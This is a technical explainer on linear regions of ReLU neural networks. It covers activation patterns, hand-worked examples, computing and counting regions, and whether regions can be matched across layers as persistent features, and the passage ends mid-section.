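# Whether linear regions of a neural network can be tracked across layers as one persistent feature

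## What linear regions are, and what tracking one would mean

A linear region of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector). Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of artificial neuron, divide their input space into finitely many such regions. Some interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned by examining their internals, have proposed describing networks in terms of these regions or groups of neighbouring ones. But each layer of a network has its own space, divided in its own way. Anyone who wants to treat a region as a unit of meaning has to explain what would make a region at layer 3 the same as one at layer 7.

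### Neurons, layers and activation space

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, which is why the vocabulary is geometric.

A neuron multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. ReLU passes a positive pre-activation on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that all read the same list. Write each neuron's weights as one row of a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and the biases as a vector $b_\ell$, and the whole of layer $\ell$ fits on one line:

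$$x_\ell = \max(0,\; W_\ell\, x_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, the maximum applies to each entry separately, and the entries of $x_\ell$ are the activations of layer $\ell$, which are the input to the next layer. The activation space of layer $\ell$ is the space of its possible outputs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has a 1,000-dimensional activation space. After the last of these hidden layers, the network applies one more weight matrix and bias, without a ReLU, to produce its output.

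### How neurons cut space

A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. For a neuron in the first layer, the inputs with a pre-activation of exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane and off for inputs on the other. Ten neurons give ten hyperplanes, which divide the input space into cells. A list of ten ones and zeros, recording which neurons are on, identifies the cell that contains a given input. Extending this list to all the hidden layers gives the activation pattern, which some papers call a codeword, a spline code or a submask.

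Neurons in later layers also have flat boundaries, but only in the space of their own inputs. In the network's input space, these boundaries have kinks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, such a boundary lies on a single hyperplane within each region formed by the earlier layers, and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary.

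*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, a first layer of two neurons and a second layer of four. The first layer cuts the input square into four pieces. The second layer cuts one of these into 11 parts and two others into five parts each. It leaves the last piece whole, because both first-layer neurons are off there and pass on no information about the input. That makes 22 regions, although six neurons allow 64 on/off patterns. In one of the pieces with five parts, for example, all four second-layer neurons depend on a single quantity and switch on in turn as it passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, which rules out any pattern where the last neuron is on and one of the other three is off.

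ReLU is the only step in all of this that is not already affine. Hold the activation pattern fixed and it becomes affine too, since for each neuron it now just multiplies by one or by zero. Sudjianto and colleagues put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell$ for each layer. With two hidden layers, the output is then

$$W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x_0 \;+\; \left(W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3\right)$$

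which is one matrix times the input, plus one constant vector. This is exact. Every input with that pattern goes through the same affine map.

### Activation regions and linear regions

An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. It is always convex, because each neuron's state adds one linear inequality. A linear region is a maximal connected open set of inputs on which the network computes one affine map. Much of the literature confuses the two.

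*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network that illustrates the difference. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer computes $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. The second layer applies ReLU to $-a+b-c$, $b$ and $c$, and the output is the first result minus the second plus the third.

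| Inputs | Layer 1 pattern | Layer 2 pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<0,\ y>0$ | 010 | 110 | $0$ |
| $x>0,\ y>x$ | 110 | 110 | $-x$ |
| $x>0,\ 0<y<x$ | 110 | 010 | $-y$ |
| $x>0,\ y<0$ | 101 | 001 | $-y$ |
| $x<0,\ y<0$ | 001 | 001 | $-y$ |

Two further patterns occur only on the line $y=0$. The table lists five activation regions but only three linear regions, because the three areas with output $-y$ join into one non-convex region. In the lower half of the plane, the neuron that takes $x$ as input switches on or off without affecting the output, because the only neuron it feeds is off. When the input crosses from $y<0$ to $0<y<x$, four of the six neurons change state but the map stays the same. Crossing the diagonal $y=x$ then switches only one neuron, yet the output goes from depending on $y$ alone to depending on $x$ alone. So the number of bits that differ between two patterns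 can be a poor guide to how much the network's linear map differs between them.

This network is contrived because two of its first-layer neurons share exactly the same boundary. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions. The main exception they identify is when every neuron in a layer outputs zero on some inputs, which merges the activation regions containing those inputs. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, explicitly assume that activation regions and linear regions are the same, and note the same exception.

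Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in earlier papers. Their small network has 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 or 3 regions, depending on the definition. The choice matters when assembling regions from activation patterns. If linear regions are defined as open and connected, each one is a union of activation regions, up to its boundary. If they are defined as closed sets, this no longer holds, because a region can continue along a thin slice of its neighbour. Stargalla and colleagues report that, for this reason, a 2022 algorithm by Wang that merges activation regions with equal maps fails to produce the closed regions it was meant to find.

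### Layer, prefix and suffix patterns

To discuss tracking, we need names for parts of the pattern. The layer pattern covers a single layer, the prefix pattern covers the first layer through layer $\ell$, and the suffix pattern covers every layer after $\ell$. These three patterns describe sets in different spaces.

A prefix pattern picks out a set of inputs and fixes the affine map from those inputs to layer $\ell$. Adding a layer to the prefix can subdivide that set but never enlarge it. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) constructs regions this way for networks without biases, cutting each existing region with the next layer's neurons. The regions form a tree, so it is easy to follow a region down to the ones inside it. In the table, the quadrant with first-layer pattern 110 has two children, one for each second-layer pattern that occurs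 inside it.

A suffix pattern picks out a set of points in the activation space of layer $\ell$ and fixes the map from there to the output. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) defines such codes for any run of layers and points out that each code identifies both a region and a pathway through those layers. The last two rows of the table have different prefix patterns at layer 1 (101 and 001) and the same suffix pattern (001). Their inputs therefore share a region at layer 1 if we define regions by suffix, but not if we define them by prefix.

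A layer pattern describes one convex cell in the layer's own input space, but the network inputs that produce it can form a disconnected set. For example, two first-layer neurons can together compute $|x|$, and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation $|x|-1$ is then on for $x>1$ and for $x<-1$, but not in between.

### Features, directions and the case for regions

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as fur in a photograph or a comma in a list. Researchers have found some features in single neurons, but they have also found many neurons, called polysemantic, that respond to several unrelated features. Black and colleagues show one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

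One response is to look at directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space, or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. On this view, each direction represents a feature, and the length of the activation along it measures how strongly that feature is present. This approach has worked well enough that researchers have rebuilt some of a network's curve detectors by hand. Black and colleagues see two difficulties with the approach. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Each direction then picks up some of the signal from others, so polysemanticity returns, and the network has to rely on the ReLU threshold to suppress the interference.

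The other difficulty is that scaling up a feature at one layer can change which direction is present at the next. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU to $a$ and to $a-1$. An activation of $a=1$ gives $(1,0)$, while $a=3$ gives $(3,2)$, which points in a different direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

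Neither difficulty arises in this form inside a region, because no neuron crosses its threshold there and the network is affine. Black and colleagues add that two regions with a common boundary normally differ in one neuron, so regions with similar activation patterns should on average have similar affine maps, unless some weights are unusually large. They therefore define a feature more strictly, as a group of nearby regions (which they call "polytopes") that implement similar transformations. The network in the table is an exception to the rule that similar patterns have similar maps, which is a rule about averages.

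The drawback of working with linear regions is their number. Hanin and Rolnick show that randomly initialised networks have far fewer than the exponential maximum. They estimate about $N^d/d!$ regions for $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, whatever the depth, and training changed the count little in their experiments. The number is still large. A two-dimensional slice through the input space has about $N^2/2$ regions, or 1,800 for a network of 60 neurons, and images have hundreds of dimensions. Black and colleagues also concede that their approach replaces directions that hold everywhere with ones that hold only locally, and they are not sure the gains are worth it. Their experiments mostly found single meanings in clusters of patterns, but also found directions with a single meaning.

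### A short history

Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, introduced rectified units to an early type of neural network. According to Black and colleagues, they were also the first to note that each unit defines a hyperplane and that $N$ units can create $2^N$ regions, each with its own linear model. The next papers counted regions to measure the benefit of depth. Pascanu and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in the limit of many layers, deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this result to moderate depth and attributed the advantage to the way layers fold separate parts of their input onto one another. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally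 Competitive Networks*, examined what the patterns contain. They took the 1,000-bit pattern of the layer just before the output in a network trained on handwritten digits and found ten clusters, one per digit. The patterns from an untrained network showed no structure. A classifier that compared only the trained network's patterns made 158 errors on 10,000 test images, against 161 for the network itself. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, described deep networks as compositions of "max-affine spline operators". Black and colleagues drew on that theory in 2022 when they proposed studying regions to a field that had mostly studied neurons and directions.

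### Three claims of different strength

The claim that a linear region persists across layers can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that one can follow the inputs in a region through the network. This is true of every activation region by construction, because the map from the region to each layer is affine, so one matrix and one vector per layer determine where the whole region goes. In the network from the table, the quadrant with $x<0$ and $y>0$ maps to the points $(0,y,0)$ at layer 1, which form a ray, and to the single value 0 at the output. One can check this claim by calculation. The possible problems are geometric, because a region can flatten, as it does here, or land on top of another region's image. Following a region through the layers doesn't show that it has a meaning, since one can follow a thousand randomly chosen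 photographs just as well.

A stronger claim is that a region at one layer has a counterpart at the next. This requires a rule for choosing the counterpart, and the patterns don't provide one. The fifth bit at layer 3 and the fifth bit at layer 4 belong to unrelated neurons, the two layers may differ in width, and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. (Finkel and colleagues allow any reordering of the neurons inside each layer when they compare the pattern sets of two networks.) If the counterpart is defined as wherever the region's inputs end up, it exists by definition, and the claim is no stronger than being able to follow the inputs. A useful rule must make it possible to find that a region has no counterpart. For instance, one could define cells at each layer separately and test whether a pair of them shares more inputs than expected by chance.

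The strongest claim is that the counterpart keeps the same meaning and role, so that the whole series is one feature. Meaning here is what the inputs have in common, and role is what the later layers do with them. Finding the same inputs grouped together in each layer doesn't establish either. Srivastava and colleagues saw digit clusters in earlier layers too, though looser ones. These could be ten features persisting through the network, or each layer could be sorting the digits by different properties that happen to go with the same labels. Distinguishing the two requires changing the activations at each layer and checking whether the output responds in the same way.

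There is also some reason to expect the strongest claim to fail across many layers. Black and colleagues suggest describing depth as a "representational flow", in which layers bring together distant regions with similar meanings and separate nearby regions with different ones. If trained networks work like that, most regions will merge with others or break up before the output, and few will remain one feature throughout.

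## Computing the linear region that contains an input

Computing the activation region around a single input takes one forward pass, one matrix product per layer and at most one small optimisation problem per neuron. Joining this region with neighbouring activation regions where the network computes the same map gives the linear region. Listing all of a network's regions is much harder and is feasible only for small networks.

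### From a forward pass to a set of inequalities

Run the input through the network and record which hidden neurons are on, which fixes the diagonal matrix $D_\ell$ of ones and zeros for each layer $\ell$. Then build the affine map one layer at a time, starting from $A_0 = I$ (the identity matrix) and $c_0 = 0$:

$$G_\ell = W_\ell A_{\ell-1}, \qquad g_\ell = W_\ell\, c_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$$

$$A_\ell = D_\ell\, G_\ell, \qquad c_\ell = D_\ell\, g_\ell$$

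For every input $x$ in the region, $G_\ell x + g_\ell$ is the vector of pre-activations at layer $\ell$, and $A_\ell x + c_\ell$ is the vector of activations. Multiplying by $D_\ell$ zeroes the rows of the neurons that are off. After the last hidden layer $L$, the output is $W_{L+1}(A_L x + c_L) + b_{L+1}$. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) appends a 1 to the input, so that each layer's weights and biases fit into one matrix and the whole map becomes a single matrix product.

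*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) points out that the map's matrix is the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Standard software computes the Jacobian automatically, which gives a shortcut for finding the map. The offset is then the network's output minus the Jacobian times the input.

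The matrices $G_\ell$ also describe the region. Write $G_{\ell,i}$ for row $i$ of $G_\ell$. Neuron $i$ of layer $\ell$ keeps its state as long as

$$G_{\ell,i}\,x + g_{\ell,i} > 0 \ \text{ (if it is on)}, \qquad G_{\ell,i}\,x + g_{\ell,i} \le 0 \ \text{ (if it is off)}.$$

Each of a network's $N$ hidden neurons gives one inequality that is linear in the original input, regardless of the neuron's layer. The activation region is the set of inputs that satisfy all $N$ inequalities. Keeping only the inequalities from layers 1 to $\ell$ gives the region of the prefix pattern. Starting the recursion at layer $\ell$ and treating that layer's activations as the input gives the region of a suffix pattern.

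Some of these inequalities may be redundant because the others imply them. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) removes them by linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Each inequality has the form $a_i^\top x \le r_i$. The test for inequality $i$ maximises $a_i^\top x$ subject to the other remaining inequalities, and inequality $i$ is redundant if the maximum is no larger than $r_i$. A redundant inequality must be removed before the next test, because two identical inequalities each make the other redundant, and testing both against the full list would delete both. The inequalities left at the end define the region's flat sides, or facets, and identify the neurons that form its border.

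Convolutions and batch normalisation (with its constants frozen after training) are affine, so the same recursion covers them. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) extends exact region-finding to networks that add the outputs of earlier layers to the input of a later one. In the notation above, a layer that also receives the output of layer $k$ uses $A_{\ell-1} + A_k$ and $c_{\ell-1} + c_k$ in place of $A_{\ell-1}$ and $c_{\ell-1}$, and nothing else changes. Smooth activation functions have no on/off switch, so they need different treatment.

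### A network worked by hand

Take a network with a single input $x$. Its first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, and $t$ is the first minus the second. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(4t-2)$, and the output is again the first minus the second. In matrix form:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=b_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\4&-4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_3=0$$

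At $x=0.3$, the first-layer pre-activations are $0.6$ and $-0.8$, so the first-layer pattern is 10 and $t=0.6$. The second-layer pre-activations are $1.2$ and $0.4$, so the second-layer pattern is 11, and the output is $0.8$.

The mask $D_1$ sets the second row of $W_1$ to zero, which leaves $A_1=(2,0)^\top$ and $c_1=(0,0)^\top$. Multiplying by $W_2$ and adding the second-layer bias gives $G_2=(4,8)^\top$ and $g_2=(0,-2)^\top$. Both second-layer neurons are on, so the output is $4x-(8x-2)=2-4x$. At $x=0.3$ this is $0.8$, as expected.

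The four neurons give four inequalities:

$$2x>0,\qquad 4x-2\le 0,\qquad 4x>0,\qquad 8x-2>0$$

The last inequality requires $x>0.25$, which makes $2x>0$ and $4x>0$ redundant, so the region is $0.25<x\le 0.5$. Its lower bound comes from the second neuron of layer 2 and its upper bound from the second neuron of layer 1.

Repeating the calculation for other inputs between 0 and 1 gives four regions:

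| Region | Layer 1 pattern | Layer 2 pattern | $t$ | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0.25)$ | 10 | 10 | $2x$ | $4x$ | $4$ |
| $(0.25,\ 0.5)$ | 10 | 11 | $2x$ | $2-4x$ | $-4$ |
| $(0.5,\ 0.75)$ | 11 | 11 | $2-2x$ | $4x-2$ | $4$ |
| $(0.75,\ 1)$ | 11 | 10 | $2-2x$ | $4-4x$ | $-4$ |

The output is a zigzag with two peaks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $t$ rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second layer receives almost every value twice, which matters for matching. The pattern is 00, 00 below 0 and 11, 00 above 1, and the output is zero in both places. The whole line therefore has six linear regions, or five under the definition that allows a region to have separate pieces.

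The same numbers show how close an input is to leaving its region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance to the nearest boundary as

$$\min_{\ell,\,i}\ \frac{|G_{\ell,i}\,x+g_{\ell,i}|}{\lVert G_{\ell,i}\rVert}$$

At $x=0.3$ the four ratios are $0.3$, $0.2$, $0.3$ and $0.05$. The smallest belongs to the second neuron of layer 2, whose boundary is $0.05$ away, at $0.25$.

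### Boundaries that leave the function unchanged

Suppose the first layer has a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)$, with an outgoing weight of zero. It switches on at $x=0.1$, which splits the first region of the table into two activation regions with patterns (100, 10) and (101, 10). The output is $4x$ in both, so there are now five activation regions between 0 and 1 but still four linear regions.

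Finding such cases requires comparing the affine maps as well as the activation patterns. Stargalla and colleagues' rule for open, connected linear regions is to merge two full-dimensional activation regions if they have the same affine map and share a border with one dimension fewer than the input space. Touching only at a corner isn't enough. Linear programming can check for such a border in polynomial time.

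Whether two inputs lie in the same linear region also depends on the layer at which the map ends, so a claim that they do is incomplete unless it specifies that layer. The new neuron does change the map from the input to layer 1, whose activations are $(2x, 0, 0)$ on one side of $x = 0.1$ and $(2x, 0, x-0.1)$ on the other, but this boundary disappears at layer 2.

Papers still use the terms inconsistently. Joyce and Verschelde define a linear region as a connected region on which the network's map is linear, but their algorithm produces one region per activation pattern. For the network with the extra neuron, it would list five linear regions between 0 and 1, while their definition gives four. Stargalla and colleagues classify earlier papers by the definition they use, and the four papers from 2026 in their list use four different definitions. Counts from different papers can therefore be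 compared only after checking what each paper counted.

### How many regions there are

Along a line, a layer of $n$ neurons can cut each existing piece into at most $n+1$, so the number of regions is at most the product of $n_\ell+1$ over all layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) compares exact counts along lines with this bound, which is about 39 million for one of its architectures, five layers of 32 neurons. The network in the worked example has six regions out of a possible nine. Each further layer of the same kind doubles the number of pieces between 0 and 1, so ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, would give 1,024.

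Random networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that at initialisation the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons. A neuron adds many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times along the line, and with ordinary random weights it doesn't oscillate that much. In their experiments the constant of proportionality was close to 1, which would mean about 160 regions for the network with a bound of 39 million. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a zigzag network similar to the one in the worked example, which destroyed most of the teeth.

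Hanin and Rolnick also tracked the number of regions while training networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The number dropped slightly early in training and then recovered. For a network with $N$ neurons, the average distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$. In their other 2019 paper, on activation patterns, they found similarly stable counts when they trained networks on random data.

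These results count regions on lines and planes, and the full input space can contain far more. The estimate of $N^d/d!$ regions for $d$ inputs applies when there are many more neurons than inputs. With fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound is $2^N$, the number of possible on/off patterns of $N$ neurons. In a single layer with randomly placed hyperplanes, all of these patterns occur. So one layer of 60 random neurons on 784-pixel images has $2^{60}$ regions, or about $10^{18}$, while a two-dimensional slice crosses only about 1,800 of them.

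Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. A fast method would also quickly count the solutions to a huge class of combinatorial problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. With two hidden layers, just deciding whether the network's function has more than one linear region is NP-complete. The proof converts a logical formula with true/false variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere except near the combinations of zeros and ones that satisfy the formula. If no combination satisfies it, the network outputs zero everywhere and has a single region. A fast test for a second region would therefore also quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

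This particular hardness result doesn't apply to activation regions, where the question is trivial because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight already creates two. For linear regions in networks with three or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time method can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are false. All of these are worst-case results, and they don't affect the calculation for a single input, which needs at most $N$ linear programs.

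### Enumeration, slices and sampling

Exact enumeration is possible for small networks. The naive method tests all $2^N$ patterns, although only six of the 16 in the worked network have any inputs. A tree search avoids testing most of the patterns that have no inputs. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a search that fixes the neurons' states one at a time, inside a box of inputs between $-10$ and $10$. At each step, a linear program checks whether any inputs are left, and the search abandons the branch if there are none.

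Another approach starts in one region and moves to its neighbours. Woods and colleagues use this to explain individual decisions. They start from the region around an input and move outwards until they reach one where the network gives the alternative answer, which avoids enumerating the rest. Only bits whose inequality survived the redundancy test can lead to a neighbour when flipped, so their description of the neighbours as the patterns reached by flipping any one bit is too broad. For example, the region $(0.25, 0.5)$ has pattern 10, 11, and flipping the first bit gives 00, 11, which no input produces.

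Flipping one bit at a time can also miss real neighbours. In the worked network, crossing $x=0$ from right to left turns off the first neuron of each layer at once, so the pattern goes from 10, 10 to 00, 00, which a march that flips single bits never reaches. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, designed their enumeration method for networks with such coinciding boundaries. They use networks to certify that control systems are stable, and many boundaries in those networks meet at the origin. The method crosses facets and processes separate branches of the region tree in parallel. They report that, on their own benchmarks, it enumerates regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

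The computation scales to much larger inputs when it is restricted to a two-dimensional slice of input space. A slice consists of the inputs $p + \alpha u + \beta v$, where the point $p$ and the directions $u$ and $v$ are fixed. Replacing the first layer's weights $W_1$ by $W_1[u\ v]$ and its biases $b_1$ by $W_1 p + b_1$ gives a network with two inputs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to which all the formulas above apply. Hanin and Rolnick used this method to count regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The result is exact within the plane. Activation regions are convex, so each appears as at most one polygon, and different polygons always belong to different activation regions. But linear regions need not be convex, so two pieces that look separate in the plane may be parts of one linear region that connects outside it.

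Sampling takes the least computation and is the only practical method for describing how a large network treats a dataset. It consists of running the data through the network and collecting the distinct activation patterns. The number found can't exceed the number of inputs, so 60,000 images reveal at most 60,000 activation regions. Sattelberg and colleagues note that networks typically have more non-empty regions than training examples. Some regions are too small to contain any of the data, and others lie where no data occur. Regions without data are mostly irrelevant to a claim about how a network groups real photographs, but a sample isn't enough to establish that every input in a region shares some property.

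### Common mistakes

Papers handle ties at zero differently, though for most neurons these ties occur only on a thin boundary. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, count zero as off, as the inequalities above do, so every input belongs to exactly one region. Hanin and Rolnick require strict inequalities on both sides, so boundary points belong to no region. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, include the boundaries, so a boundary point belongs to several regions.

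But a tie can cover a region of full size. In the worked network, the whole first layer is off for $x<0$, so $t=0$ and the first neuron of layer 2 has a pre-activation of zero on that half-line. If zero counts as on, the pattern there is 00, 10 instead of 00, 00. With strict inequalities, the half-line belongs to no activation region. Such a tie occurs when a neuron has zero bias and receives only zeros, so it is a risk in networks without biases and in newly initialised networks, whose biases often start at zero. Hanin and Rolnick gave their networks tiny random biases to prevent regions from collapsing in this way.

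Rounding can change an input's activation pattern near a boundary. A pre-activation that should be exactly zero may come out as $10^{-8}$ or $-10^{-8}$, so two machines can give the same input different patterns. Larger networks have more inputs at risk because the typical distance to the nearest boundary shrinks as $1/N$. Linear-programming software also allows slight violations of its constraints, so a very thin region can appear empty, or an impossible pattern can appear to have inputs. A sensible precaution is to store each input's distance to the nearest boundary with its pattern and set aside inputs whose distance is close to the rounding error.

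Another easy mistake is to write a later layer's inequalities with the unmasked weights of earlier layers. At $x=0.3$, leaving out $D_1$ changes the condition for the second neuron of layer 2 from $8x-2>0$ to $6-8x>0$. The computed region is then $(0, 0.5]$, twice its true length. It still contains the input, so checking that it does won't reveal the mistake.

Running other points from the computed region through the network will often catch such errors. For example, in Joyce and Verschelde's two-input walkthrough, one side of the region lies on the line $20x-11y=4$. With the weights and biases they list, it should lie on $20x-11y=11$, because the printed offset for layer 2 omits $W_2b_1$, the contribution of the first layer's biases. The point $(0.55, 0.4)$ lies inside the printed region, where the inequalities require the first of the two second-layer pre-activations to be positive and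 the second negative. A forward pass gives $-4.4$ and $1.85$, the opposite signs.

Finally, an activation pattern found by sampling identifies a region but doesn't show how far it extends. If a dataset contains only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the worked network produces two patterns, and the sample misses the two middle regions. The first pattern appears to cover only 0.1 to 0.2, although its region runs from 0 to 0.25. Regions are convex, so every input between two inputs with the same pattern lies in the same region, but only the inequalities show where that region ends. Even if all the sampled inputs with some pattern are pictures of cats, the rest of the region may contain pictures of other things, or inputs that don't resemble anything recognizable.

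## Choosing what counts as the same region at another layer

There are five obvious criteria for treating regions at two different layers as the same: they contain the same inputs, have the same layer pattern, have the same prefix pattern, have the same suffix pattern, or apply the same affine map. Prefix and suffix patterns link every region to one at the next layer in any ReLU network, even an untrained one. Layer patterns and affine maps give no direct match.

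With each step deeper into the network, a prefix pattern gains a layer's bits, which can only split regions, and a suffix pattern loses a layer's bits, which can only merge them. A layer pattern replaces one layer's bits with another's, so regions can both split and merge.

### Same inputs

Under the most literal criterion, two regions are the same if they contain exactly the same inputs. A prefix region at layer $\ell$ has an exact match at layer $\ell+1$ only if no neuron of layer $\ell+1$ switches on or off inside it. In the worked network, which has one input $x$ and two hidden layers of two neurons each, the first layer divides the line into $x\le 0$, $0<x\le 0.5$ and $x>0.5$. The second layer splits both regions to the right of zero, so only $x\le 0$ has an exact match. The whole first layer is off in that region, so the second layer receives no information about the input there.

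Exact equality is too strict a criterion for large regions, and it is also too easy to satisfy for tiny ones. On a finite dataset, once each data point is alone in its region, later layers cannot split the data any further, so every region "persists" to the output.

### Prefix patterns only split

Let $P_\ell(s_1,\dots,s_\ell)$ be the set of inputs that produce patterns $s_1,\dots,s_\ell$ in the first $\ell$ layers. Every region at layer $\ell+1$ lies inside exactly one region at layer $\ell$.

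The proof is short. An input in $P_{\ell+1}(s_1,\dots,s_{\ell+1})$ has the patterns $s_1,\dots,s_\ell$ and also the pattern $s_{\ell+1}$, so

$$P_{\ell+1}(s_1,\dots,s_\ell,s_{\ell+1})\subseteq P_\ell(s_1,\dots,s_\ell).$$

Each region at layer $\ell+1$ lies in only one region at layer $\ell$, because each input has only one prefix pattern. Every input in $P_\ell(s_1,\dots,s_\ell)$ also has exactly one pattern at layer $\ell+1$, so the smaller regions cover the larger one without overlapping. Each region thus has one ancestor at every earlier layer and one or more descendants at every later layer.

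The number of descendants at the next layer has a simple upper bound. Inside the region, each of that layer's $n$ neurons has a flat boundary. If the map from the region to layer $\ell$ has rank $r$ (the number of dimensions that survive), there are at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}$$

descendants. In Sudjianto and colleagues' example, whose second layer has four neurons, the first-layer pieces have ranks 2, 1, 1 and 0. The formula gives 11, 5, 5 and 1, exactly the numbers of parts they found.

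A neuron in a later layer doesn't necessarily cut every region formed by earlier layers. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network whose three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a ring that splits each of the six outer regions in two and misses the middle one, so the network has 13 regions.

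The family tree of regions is also a decision tree. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a network into a tree that checks one neuron at a time and has an affine map at the end of each path. A prefix pattern up to a given layer is a path from the root to the level where that layer ends. For ReLU networks the conversion is exact, regardless of how the weights were obtained.

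### Suffix patterns only merge

A suffix pattern $(s_{\ell+1},\dots,s_L)$ defines a region $Q_\ell(s_{\ell+1},\dots,s_L)$ in the activation space of layer $\ell$, consisting of the points $z$ that produce those patterns in the remaining hidden layers. Let $F_{\ell+1}(z)=\max(0,\,W_{\ell+1}z+b_{\ell+1})$ be the next layer. The claim is that $F_{\ell+1}$ maps each of these regions into a single region of the next layer's activation space.

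To see why, take any $z$ in the region. Running $z$ through the rest of the network means applying $F_{\ell+1}$ and then layers $\ell+2$ to $L$. So if we start from $F_{\ell+1}(z)$ instead, those later layers produce the same patterns as before:

$$F_{\ell+1}\big(Q_\ell(s_{\ell+1},s_{\ell+2},\dots,s_L)\big)\subseteq Q_{\ell+1}(s_{\ell+2},\dots,s_L).$$

The right-hand side omits $s_{\ell+1}$, so all regions that differ only in that pattern merge, and no region can split. The last hidden layer has no later patterns to compare, so its whole activation space is one region.

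In the worked network, prefix patterns give one region in the input space, three at layer 1 and six at layer 2, while suffix patterns give six, three and one, respectively. The intervals $(0, 0.25)$ and $(0.75, 1)$ are separate regions of the input space but belong to the same suffix region at layer 1, because both have layer-2 pattern 10.

This kind of merging differs from overlap because the two sets of points need not meet. At layer 1, the interval $(0,0.25)$ becomes a line segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0)$, and $(0.75,1)$ becomes a segment from $(1.5,1)$ to $(2,2)$. The segments are well apart, but the rest of the network applies the same affine map to both.

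Black and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice through the 40,768-dimensional input to a late layer of InceptionV1, showing the boundaries from all the neurons after that point. They noted that an earlier layer would have many more boundaries. This should also be true of an untrained network, since an earlier layer has more neurons after it. A fall in the number of suffix regions is therefore not enough to support their suggestion that layers bring together distant regions with similar meanings.

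The proof assumes that a layer's activations determine everything the later layers compute. If a skip connection carries an earlier layer's output past layer $\ell$, a point in the activation space of layer $\ell$ no longer determines the later activation patterns. One then has to define the regions on the activations of both layers together.

### Layer patterns split and merge

Going from the pattern of one layer to the pattern of the next removes one set of bits and adds another, so regions can split and merge in the same step. The worked network is enough to prove this:

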